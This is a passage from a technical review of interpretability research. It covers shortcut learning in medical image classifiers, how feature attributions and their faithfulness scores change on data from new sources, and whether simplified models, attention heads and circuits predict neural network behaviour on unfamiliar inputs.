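| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
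| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network seemed to perform at the original sources. None of this improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. But the gap between the two AUC columns was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets and almost disappeared for the balanced one.

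This experiment tests whether the classifier uses the hospital as a shortcut, and nobody has to specify which pixels reveal the hospital. That helps because the clues were spread across the image. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. An engineer who erased the token and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the classifier didn't use the hospital as a shortcut.

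In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) followed recently published systems in training networks on 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH. The networks could therefore use any systematic difference between the sources as a sign of the disease. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

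Heatmaps often highlighted the left and right markers, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the healthy patient's X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the COVID-19 patient's. They compared these changes with those from 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. No random swap lowered the odds for the COVID-19 patient's X-ray as much, and only four raised the odds for the healthy patient's X-ray more. This is convincing for that pair of images, but a claim about the classifier's general behaviour requires the same test on many pairs.

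The heatmaps also highlighted patients' shoulders, which tended to be higher in the images with COVID-19. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a healthy patient's X-ray to the top corners, the estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold.

Even if the networks had performed well at another hospital, they could still have been relying on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that some potential shortcuts, such as the patient's position and sex, could work at both sets of hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network could improve its predictions by recognizing men, without detecting the disease. The researchers therefore recommend examining what a model uses as well as testing it on data from elsewhere.

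### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of heatmaps can accept all of this and still argue that a test needs a hypothesis. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag through a heatmap and the aeroplane borders through clustering. DeGrave and colleagues saw the markers and shoulders highlighted in heatmaps before they edited either. In each case, the researchers suspected a shortcut because of a heatmap and confirmed it with an edit. On this view, false alarms don't matter much, because edits will expose them with little effort.

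This is a good argument for using heatmaps as one source of ideas. They are most likely to help if the shortcut is visible and in a consistent place, and if someone examines many images. Adebayo and colleagues add that the images must contain the mark and the heatmap must explain the score for the class associated with that mark. An engineer who doesn't yet suspect a mark can't choose images this way, but can use a large and varied sample.

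However, the success stories don't show how many shortcuts heatmaps missed, and Adebayo and colleagues' results for blur suggest it could be many. They also don't show that heatmaps were necessary. If a heatmap mainly highlights whatever stands out, looking at the images might suggest the same hypotheses. DeGrave and colleagues could see the differences in markers and borders by averaging the X-rays from each source, without using a classifier. A fair test would plant shortcuts, give one group of engineers heatmaps and another only the images and the classifier's mistakes, and count how many of the shortcuts each group found.

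Some shortcuts are practically invisible in both images and heatmaps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to look for them in the data with networks that each detect a particular difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method shows that a shortcut is available, but an engineer would still have to change the sharpness or contrast of many X-rays to find out whether a particular classifier uses it.

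## Checking explanations on data from a different source

Tests on X-rays from other hospitals showed that some classifiers had learned shortcuts. Explanations need the same kind of check, because people often keep relying on them after the data change. Suppose the bank opens its branch in the richer city and finds that applicants' SHAP attributions look different there. The classifier may be treating the new applicants differently, the explanation method may be less accurate for them, or the bank may have changed the background data, which changes what the attributions mean.

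### Three causes of a changed explanation

The bank's original formula, $2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{missed payments} - 4$, with income in tens of thousands, illustrates the change of meaning. The applicant who earns 50,000 and has missed one payment scores 10 − 3 − 4 = 3. Against the old branch's average applicant, the attributions are 2 for income and 3 for missed payments. In the richer city, the average applicant earns 60,000 and has missed one payment. If the bank uses applicants from that city as the background, the same applicant's attributions become −2 and 0, although the score is still 3. The choice of background similarly affected the attributions for the score $x_1x_2$.

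Li and Ting's definition of feature attribution requires the explained input, the background data and the classifier's training data to come from the same distribution. On a strict reading, no attribution for the new city's applicants would be valid until the bank retrained its classifier on their data. This standard is demanding because the bank has to explain its decisions in the meantime.

The classifier's formula stays the same unless the bank retrains it, but new inputs can fall in ranges that the old ones rarely reached. If the score stops rising once income passes 60,000, a raise makes no difference to many more applicants in the richer city. An explanation method can also become less faithful if the score curves more sharply around the new inputs or features interact more strongly there.

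The bank can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| New meaning of the numbers | Attributions calculated with the old background and with the new one | Classifier, inputs and explanation method |
| Different behavior of the classifier | Effects of directly changing a feature in old inputs and in new ones | Classifier and size of the change |
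| Less faithful method | How well attributions predict such effects in old inputs and in new ones | Classifier, method and background |

The bank should keep the old background data while it looks for changes. If each branch's own data is used as its background, the linear formula gives income an average attribution of zero at both branches, so the averages don't show the difference in income between the cities.

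### Faithfulness scores on unfamiliar reviews

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, measured how faithful explanations of BERT classifiers are when the text comes from a new source. They trained each classifier to label reviews from one dataset as positive or negative, then tested it without retraining on that dataset and the two others in its group. One group contained single sentences from movie reviews (SST), full movie reviews (IMDB) and restaurant reviews (Yelp). The other contained Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry items and musical instruments, which could also be labeled neutral. This gave six tests on a familiar source and 12 on a new one.

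Chrysostomou and Aletras compared five attribution methods with a baseline that gave every word a random score. The simplest method uses the network's attention weights, and "scaled attention" multiplies each weight by its gradient. InputXGrad multiplies the numbers that represent a word by their gradients. Integrated Gradients and DeepLift both compare the text with a blank reference input, and DeepLift measures how much each neuron's activity differs between the two.

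Two measures test whether the highest-scoring words, called the rationale $R$, matter to the classifier. Sufficiency is high if these words alone are enough for the prediction, and comprehensiveness is high if removing them makes the classifier much less confident. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted label when it reads the full text $x$. Then

$$\text{Suff}(R) = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(x) - p(R)\bigr), \qquad \text{Comp}(R) = \max\bigl(0,\; p(x) - p(x \setminus R)\bigr),$$

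where $p(R)$ is the probability of the same label when the classifier sees only the rationale, and $p(x \setminus R)$ is the probability when it sees everything else. Some classifiers favor a label even when the input is blank, so Chrysostomou and Aletras correct for this:

$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{\text{Suff}(R) - \text{Suff}(0)}{1 - \text{Suff}(0)}, \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{\text{Comp}(R)}{1 - \text{Suff}(0)}.$$

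Here $\text{Suff}(0)$ is the sufficiency of a blank input. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a review is positive, and 50% confident when the input is blank. If it is 80% confident from the rationale alone, the normalized sufficiency is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If it is 70% confident without the rationale, the normalized comprehensiveness is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged these scores over rationales containing the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

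Many faithfulness scores went up on new sources, although explanations were expected to be less faithful there. For the classifier trained on Yelp, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on other Yelp reviews, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. The random baseline also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's lead stayed at 0.04. Scaled attention's sufficiency rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on SST, but the baseline rose from 0.23 to 0.41, which cut the lead from 0.09 to 0.04. Across the 12 tests, the random baseline's comprehensiveness was higher on the new source in ten, but its sufficiency was higher in only four.

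The table shows comprehensiveness for the classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments.

| Method | Instruments | Digital music | Pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| DeepLift | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| InputXGrad | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Scaled attention | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

On pantry reviews, attention and DeepLift did worse than random highlighting, and Integrated Gradients did barely better. Only scaled attention clearly beat random highlighting, as it did throughout the study. Attention was no better than random even on the familiar instrument reviews, though its score of 0.26 alone does not show this.

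The raw score from a word-deletion test is misleading because deleting any words leaves text unlike anything the classifier learned from. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attributions as faithful only if they predict the effects of changing the input and the classifier was trained on inputs changed in that way. Tests that delete words usually fail the second condition, so part of the drop in confidence comes from the damage to the text. A classifier can be more sensitive to this damage when the text comes from an unfamiliar source.

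The normalization can also inflate scores. If the classifier's confidence is 40 percentage points above its blank-input level, a drop of 10 points gives a comprehensiveness of 0.25. If the classifier is less confident on unfamiliar text and starts only 20 points above that level, the same drop gives 0.5. Scores for random highlighting are inflated in the same way, so Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on new data only if it scores higher than random highlighting, and trusting it more the larger the gap.

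The examples also show that the training source affects which words a classifier uses. For the pantry review "Delicious and at a good price. would recommend", scaled attention highlighted "delicious" in the classifier trained on pantry reviews. The two classifiers trained on music-related reviews relied on more general words, such as "good" and "would recommend". A list of one classifier's important words may therefore be a poor guide to another classifier, even if both perform the same task.

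A system can avoid some of these problems if one part selects words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested one such system, HardKuma, on text from new sources. In nine of the 12 tests, it did not perform significantly worse than a similar network that received the full text. This is weak evidence that the two perform equally well, because each test used only five training runs. In one of the nine, HardKuma averaged 65.7 points against the other network's 71.9, but its results varied so much that the difference wasn't significant. Such a system also guarantees only which words the predictor received, and doesn't explain why the selector chose them.

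### Later tests against random highlighting

In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) repeated these tests with BERT classifiers trained to resist small changes to the input. They also trained the attention weights to match the attributions from Integrated Gradients. The table compares the original and retrained classifiers, both trained on instrument reviews and tested on pantry reviews.

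| Method | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, retrained | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Attention | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| DeepLift | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| InputXGrad | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Scaled attention | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

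Attention's sufficiency nearly tripled, but random highlighting improved almost as much, so attention went from slightly behind random to slightly ahead. DeepLift did improve relative to random highlighting, with its comprehensiveness going from 0.02 below random to 0.34 above. Integrated Gradients' comprehensiveness fell sharply, but its lead over random grew from 0.02 to 0.04. Li and colleagues also averaged over slightly different shares of words than the original study, which is another reason to compare leads over random highlighting instead of raw scores.

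Most of the benefit seems to come from making the classifier more robust. On SST, leaving out the robustness training reduced the comprehensiveness of scaled attention from 0.56 to 0.33, while leaving out the training on attributions reduced it only to 0.54. This fits the mathematical result that gradients are more informative when a classifier's score has limited curvature.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention and gradients on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They did not train models on one source and test them on another, so their work doesn't directly replicate the earlier study. But it shows that newer models also need a random baseline, and it provides a practical way to use one:

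1. Keep the 20% of words with the highest attributions, remove the rest, and measure how much of the original prediction remains.
2. Do the same with 50 random sets containing the same number of words from the same text.
3. Calculate the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, and average it over many texts. A win rate of 50% is what chance would produce.
4. Repeat the test with a different way of removing words, such as replacing them with words from other texts.

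Many texts are necessary because one text provides little evidence. An explanation that beats 46 of 50 random sets on one text has a win rate of 92%, but a random set would do at least this well about 10% of the time.

Basu and Chakraborty tested 56 combinations of model, dataset and method in English by deleting words, and 18 had win rates below 50%. Some were close to chance, such as 49.6%, but others were far below it, with the lowest at 29.5% for gradients in GPT-2. Gradients often highlighted function words at the start of a sentence and missed the words that mattered for the task.

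The conclusion sometimes reversed when the researchers replaced words instead of deleting them. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen, the win rates were almost identical, at 77.3% and 77.5%, which is much better evidence that the explanations are faithful.

Changing the source of the text also affected the results, even within one language. Attention in GPT-2 had a win rate of 52.4% on reviews originally written in German and 34.1% on English reviews translated into German. In French, its win rate was higher on the translated reviews, at 37.6% compared with 15.8% on the originals. A faithfulness test on one collection of reviews may therefore not apply to another collection in the same language.

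Even with a baseline, a method's lead could change between sources because of text length alone. IMDB reviews average about 250 words and SST sentences 17, so a tenth of the words is about 25 in one case and two in the other. Random words are also a weak baseline. A dictionary of emotional words would probably beat them for most sentiment classifiers, without using any information about the classifier.

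### A unit whose meaning depends on the dataset

Researchers have found a similar problem when interpreting a network's internal units. A unit, or neuron, is one of the many numbers the network computes between input and output. To find out what a unit represents, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most and look for something those inputs have in common.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, compared the sentences that most strongly activated individual units in BERT, using about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. For unit 221 in the final layer, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from a sample of novels described characters taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset suggested a clear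 meaning for the unit that the others contradicted.

The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten top sentences without knowing whether each set came from a single unit, from a random mixture of units, or from sentences drawn at random. Two people independently found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units and 82% of those for random mixtures, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. So the patterns were mostly real, but finding one was not evidence that a unit had a special meaning. The units averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

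Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the ten that activate a unit most are often neighbors on the same subject. The four datasets also occupy largely separate regions, so the sentences that activate a unit most form a different group in each dataset. People's tendency to see patterns added to the problem, and some annotators reported nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

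A word sometimes becomes steadily more common, or steadily rarer, as a unit's activation increases. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the unit-word pairs that the researchers checked had such a trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four datasets.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the illusion to polysemanticity, where one unit serves several purposes. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the illusion by studying units that promote a particular next word and checking that their top examples come from at least two datasets. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a unit responds most strongly only in certain contexts.

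These results don't measure how often feature attributions mislead people. But someone who infers how a classifier generally behaves from its most striking explanations faces a similar risk, and can reduce it by looking for the same pattern in several datasets.

### Comparing attributions to detect a shift

A bank may wait years to find out whether its new borrowers repay, but it can calculate their attributions immediately. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed using a change in the distribution of attributions as a warning that new data affect the classifier differently. Their detector works in four steps:

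1. Calculate SHAP attributions for old cases that the classifier didn't train on, and for the new cases.
2. Label each list of attributions "old" or "new".
3. Train a second classifier to predict this label from the attributions.
4. Test it on cases held out from its training. An AUC near 0.5 means that it can't tell old from new, and a higher AUC indicates a shift.

If the second classifier is a simple linear model, its coefficients also show which features' attributions have changed.

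Comparing attributions between the old and new data, with the old background for both, can reveal changes that the classifier's scores don't show. Suppose the score is $x_1 + x_2$. In the old data, $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The scores have the same distribution as before, but the attributions of $x_1$ shift from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5. If the background were recalculated from the new data, the attributions would return to their old range and a detector that compares them would find no change.

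The detector can also ignore irrelevant changes. If the classifier doesn't use age, the attribution for age stays at zero when older people start to apply. A test on the inputs alone would flag the change.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares this detector with several alternatives. In one test, two features of artificial data became increasingly correlated. In another, a classifier trained on census data was applied to data with a growing share of people from an ethnic group missing from its training data. The table shows each measure's correlation with the size of the shift, where 1 is perfect.

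| What the detector compares | Correlated features | New group |
|---|---|---|
| Each input feature separately | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| All inputs, with a second classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, using a distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a second classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SHAP attributions, with a second classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Attributions did well in both tests, but measuring the distance between old and new predictions did almost as well. The main advantage of attributions is that they help locate the change. Mougan and colleagues trained a classifier on 2014 data from California to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes, then compared its attributions on that data with those on 2018 data from US states and Puerto Rico. The attributions differed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where the difference came mainly from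 citizenship status.

An alarm can occur even when the classifier treats features the same way as before. In the example with $x_1 + x_2$, raising either feature by 1 raises the score by 1 in both the old and the new data. Mougan and colleagues describe such cases as changes in the model's behavior, but only the mix of inputs has changed. An alarm also doesn't show that explanations have become less faithful, because the detector doesn't compare attributions with the effects of changing the input.

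The absence of an alarm doesn't prove safety either, because a linear detector detects differences in averages and can miss attributions that become more spread out around the same average. The method also hasn't been shown to work for images or text, which Mougan Navarro leaves as an open question.

The detector's most serious limitation is that it doesn't use the true outcomes. Suppose a recession makes borrowers more likely to default, but their applications look the same. The classifier gives the same scores, and SHAP gives the same attributions, even though many of the bank's approvals are now mistakes. Mougan Navarro calls this concept shift, and the bank could discover it only from new repayment records.

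## Predicting a classifier's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The strictest test of an explanation is to write down its predictions for inputs that nobody has yet run through the classifier, and then run them. At the bank, an engineer could use the linear surrogate for the applicant who earns 50,000 to predict the decision about someone who earns 90,000 and has missed four payments. The surrogate gives 18 − 12 − 4 = 2, so the engineer would predict "approve". If the bank's classifier stops adding points for income above 60,000, the real score is 12 − 12 − 4 = −4, and the bank refuses the loan.

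This applicant makes a good test because the two formulas give different results. For someone earning 50,000 with three missed payments, both give −3, so the engineer couldn't learn from a correct prediction which formula the bank uses.

This section is about predicting how a model will behave on a new kind of input, whereas ExSum's test on unseen sentences predicted attributions and the faithfulness scores on unfamiliar reviews measured the effect of deleting words. Most researchers who have tried this studied the internals of neural networks rather than feature attributions. BERT, GPT-2 and most newer language models are Transformers, a type of network built around attention heads. At each position in a text, a head assigns weights to other positions, which determine how much information it takes from each. These weights show where information moves in one part of the network, but they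 don't measure how much a word contributed to the final score.

The experiments are still relevant to attributions because the reasoning is the same. In both cases, someone fits a stand-in, such as a simplified network or a LIME surrogate, to certain inputs and then uses it to draw conclusions about others. However, the size of the errors measured in the experiments doesn't carry over to attributions.

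### Simplified networks that match only on familiar data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers on strings of nested brackets such as `([]){}`, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent bracket still open. An attention head in its second layer does this by comparing a list of 32 numbers for the current position with a similar list for each earlier position.

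They simplified this head in three ways:

- **Dimensionality reduction** keeps only the few directions in which the lists vary most.
- **Clustering** replaces each list with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.
- **One-hot attention** gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position.

They fitted the dimensionality reduction and clustering simplifications to 1,000 training strings, but the one-hot attention simplification needs no data. They then ran the simplified network and counted how often it predicted the same bracket as the original.

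When the simplified version kept only four of the 32 dimensions, it agreed with the original network almost 100% of the time on strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Anyone who studied the simplified version would have underestimated the original. The simplified version's attention tended to land an even number of positions away from the right bracket, so it had kept whether the nesting depth was odd or even but represented the exact depth less precisely. That may have been enough for the easier, familiar strings.

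One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction, by slightly outperforming the original model. It matched the original on everything except strings nested more than ten levels deep, where the original predicted about 75% of the closing brackets correctly. The original often gave the right bracket the most weight but also gave some to the wrong ones, and one-hot attention removed that interference.

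Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java and simplified one head at a time, from 64 dimensions to 16. Agreement with the original network was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head, which seems to copy such words, reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which probably depend more on the neighbouring text.

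Some new inputs produced no gap. The simplified networks did as well on Java with deeper nesting as on ordinary Java, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. In another task, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Simplifying them did no extra harm when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations. High agreement on familiar data therefore didn't show which changes would produce a gap.

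Fitting the simplification to some of the new data as well might reduce the gaps. But this requires examples of the new inputs, and the simplification could still drop an important feature that varies little.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

Even perfect accuracy on familiar inputs can leave it unclear which rule a model has learned. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a formal example in which two internal models of the world fit the same observations but lead an AI system to different choices once its environment changes. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a situation by training 270 small Transformers to answer "yes" or "no" to strings of round brackets, using only strings on which two rules agree. Under the counting rule, the answer is "yes" if there are as many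 opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to have an earlier opening bracket to close.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule | Type used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `((()` | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| `)())` | No | No | No | Yes |
| `())(` | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| `))((` | Yes | No | No | No |

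The string `())(` has two brackets of each kind, but the third bracket has nothing to close, so the rules classify it differently. Li and colleagues tested the classifiers on 1,000 strings like this.

The 270 classifiers had one, two or three layers and differed in the number of heads, the random starting weights, the order of the training data and weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero during training. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the new ones, 66 applied the counting rule every time, and 61 of those had a single layer. Only three applied the nesting rule every time, though 28, including those three, applied it to at least 90% of strings. Many of the three-layer classifiers followed neither rule consistently, although Li and colleagues describe rule-following as all-or-nothing.

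Another 18 classifiers answered "yes" to unfamiliar strings that began with an opening bracket and "no" to the rest. This rule would be right on only 75% of familiar strings, so these classifiers must have used something better there. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the classifiers learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. Many other one-layer classifiers seemed to use the rule for a stage of their training. An engineer who looked only at decisions on familiar strings would have had no evidence that the 18 classifiers still used it on others.

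### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues wanted to predict each classifier's rule from its attention on familiar strings alone. They reasoned that a classifier that follows the nesting rule might track violations, which are positions where the string so far has more closing brackets than opening ones. In `())(`, the count of opening minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1, 0 after each successive character, so the third position is a violation.

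The researchers looked at the attention weights at the end of the string, where the classifier gives its answer. They called a head "hierarchical" if its weights cleanly separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. Nearly all such heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads give more weight to violations, while sign-matching heads give more weight to positions with the same status as the last one (violation or not). In `())(`, the last position is not a violation, so a sign-matching head would give more weight to positions 1, 2 and 4, and a violation-detecting head to position 3.

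Among the 180 classifiers with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings applied the nesting rule to most of the new strings. About a third of the classifiers that applied the rule to most new strings had no such head. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because few two-layer classifiers leaned strongly towards counting. None of the one-layer classifiers had a hierarchical head. This correctly suggests that they don't use nesting, but it doesn't distinguish the counting group from the first-symbol group.

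Li and colleagues therefore compared the heads with other ways of predicting which classifiers follow the nesting rule. The table shows the AUC on classifiers not used for fitting.

| Information used | Random held-out classifiers | Classifiers with an unseen combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
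| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has seen how similar classifiers turned out can predict a classifier's rule from its training settings, without looking inside it. Attention becomes useful when the combination of layers and weight decay is new. Predictions from the settings are then hardly better than guessing, but the attention heads still provide some information about the rule.

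A second task avoids this complication because all the networks had the same settings. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the correct question begins with "Does" but moving the first auxiliary puts "Doesn't" at the front. Some models had an attention head that put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in most familiar sentences. Whether a model had such a head predicted, with an AUC of 0.76, whether it would use the correct rule.

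### Patterns that predict without causing

Researchers often disable, or ablate, part of a network to check whether it matters. Li and colleagues ablated the attention in their bracket classifiers by making every head weight all earlier positions equally. If hierarchical heads implement the nesting rule, this ablation should make the classifiers follow the rule less.

That happened in classifiers with violation-detecting heads. In those with sign-matching heads, ablation made them follow the nesting rule more often, even though having such heads was good evidence that a classifier used the rule. Disabling heads one at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

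Li and colleagues got this result by sorting the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they instead sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings, as in the forecasts, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. About a quarter of the sign-matching heads had switched to favouring violations on the new strings. The heads behind the forecasts may therefore contribute causally to the nesting rule.

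The question task gives clearer evidence that attention heads can predict a model's behaviour without causing it. Ablating the heads that track the main auxiliary changed how often the models used the correct rule by less than one percentage point on average. This doesn't prove that the heads play no causal role, because other parts of the network might compensate for their loss.

Li and colleagues suggest that such backups also explain why ablation lowered the bracket classifiers' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. The effects on new strings were often large, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. The correlation may be low partly because the effects on familiar strings varied so little. Even so, an engineer who disables a component, sees no change on familiar inputs and concludes that the classifier doesn't need it could be badly wrong about new inputs.

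Predicting a network's rule and explaining how the network implements it are different tasks, so the two sets of experiments don't necessarily conflict. Friedman and colleagues' account was accurate for familiar inputs but failed to predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues found patterns that did predict such behaviour but weren't clearly responsible for it. They compare their approach to genetics, where studies link red hair to painkiller tolerance without showing that one causes the other. Such a link is enough to forecast how similar networks will behave, but it doesn't help an engineer repair a network, and it could fail for networks trained in another way. Li and colleagues also needed hundreds of networks to establish their patterns, and a bank usually has only one classifier.

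### Causal features in larger models

Other researchers have found that causal features are the better predictors. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, would answer correctly after the prompts changed. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found where the model stores the intermediate results it uses for this task.

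Their most successful method copies those intermediate results from a new prompt into the model's processing of prompts it is known to answer correctly. If the output changes as it should, the method predicts that the model will also answer the new prompt correctly. When the currency format changed, these predictions had an AUC of 0.856, compared with 0.631 for predictions based on the model's own confidence. The method was the best one for eight of the ten changes they tried.

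The advantage was smaller where researchers understood less about how the model works. On multiple-choice exam questions with distracting text, the AUC was 0.810, against 0.770 for confidence, and on ordinary exam questions confidence predicted slightly better. A feature's causal role helped with prediction but was not sufficient. Huang and colleagues found early-layer features that strongly affected the answers but were poor predictors of whether they were correct, probably because the model computes these features whether or not it makes a mistake.

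Many researchers summarise the causal structure of a network as a circuit, a small set of components that reproduces a behaviour with the rest disabled. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits for one version of a task also work for another, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. In 43 of 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit worked for the other. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did.

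In one task, a model reads a list of which object is in which box and answers a question about a particular box. A circuit for questions about the first object listed scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right answer. A researcher who had tested only questions about the first object might have concluded that the circuit explained the whole task.

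Choosing the most faithful circuit doesn't guarantee good predictions on unfamiliar inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size found by the same method, and reports cases where the more faithful one was worse at reproducing behaviour on held-out examples. In one setting, choosing the more faithful circuit in these cases lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

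Circuits may be more useful for comparing models than for predicting individual decisions. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extracted a circuit for each class, such as "dog" or "guitar", from 48 image classifiers. They did this separately for several styles of image, such as photographs and sketches, and calculated

$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i} S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} S_{ij},$$

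where $c$ is the number of classes and $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and the circuit for class $j$ in another. The score is high if a classifier recognises dogs in the same way in photographs and sketches, and uses a different circuit for guitars.

The classifiers' ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on a style missing from their training. Ranking them instead by accuracy on the familiar styles, which is much easier to measure, gave a correlation of 0.73. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking approaches the true one as the number of styles grows, assuming that more accurate classifiers always have higher scores. They checked this assumption on their 48 classifiers but did not prove it. They also warn that a high score isn't evidence that any individual prediction is correct. *Inside-Out* proposes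 circuit-based measures for choosing a vision model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards.

### From small networks to real classifiers

Bracket strings are very different from loan applications. Friedman and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used tiny networks, and Li and colleagues designed their training data to be ambiguous between rules. Real data might contain enough unusual cases to rule one of them out.

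A single clear failure refutes the claim that a stand-in that matches a network on familiar data will also match it on unfamiliar data. Small networks are the best place to demonstrate such a failure because researchers can control what is new about the inputs. Circuits have also failed to transfer in models with billions of parameters, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to small networks. But small experiments can't show how often it occurs in practice.

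Successful predictions are harder to extend to a real classifier, because Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance and could look for heads that matched one of them. Nobody has a list of the rules a real classifier might be using, and the first-symbol group shows that even a carefully designed experiment can miss one. Li and colleagues also expect useful patterns to be harder to find in larger networks, where individual heads matter less. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats prediction on unfamiliar data as a goal for interpretability, and detecting failures of generalisation as a significant open challenge.

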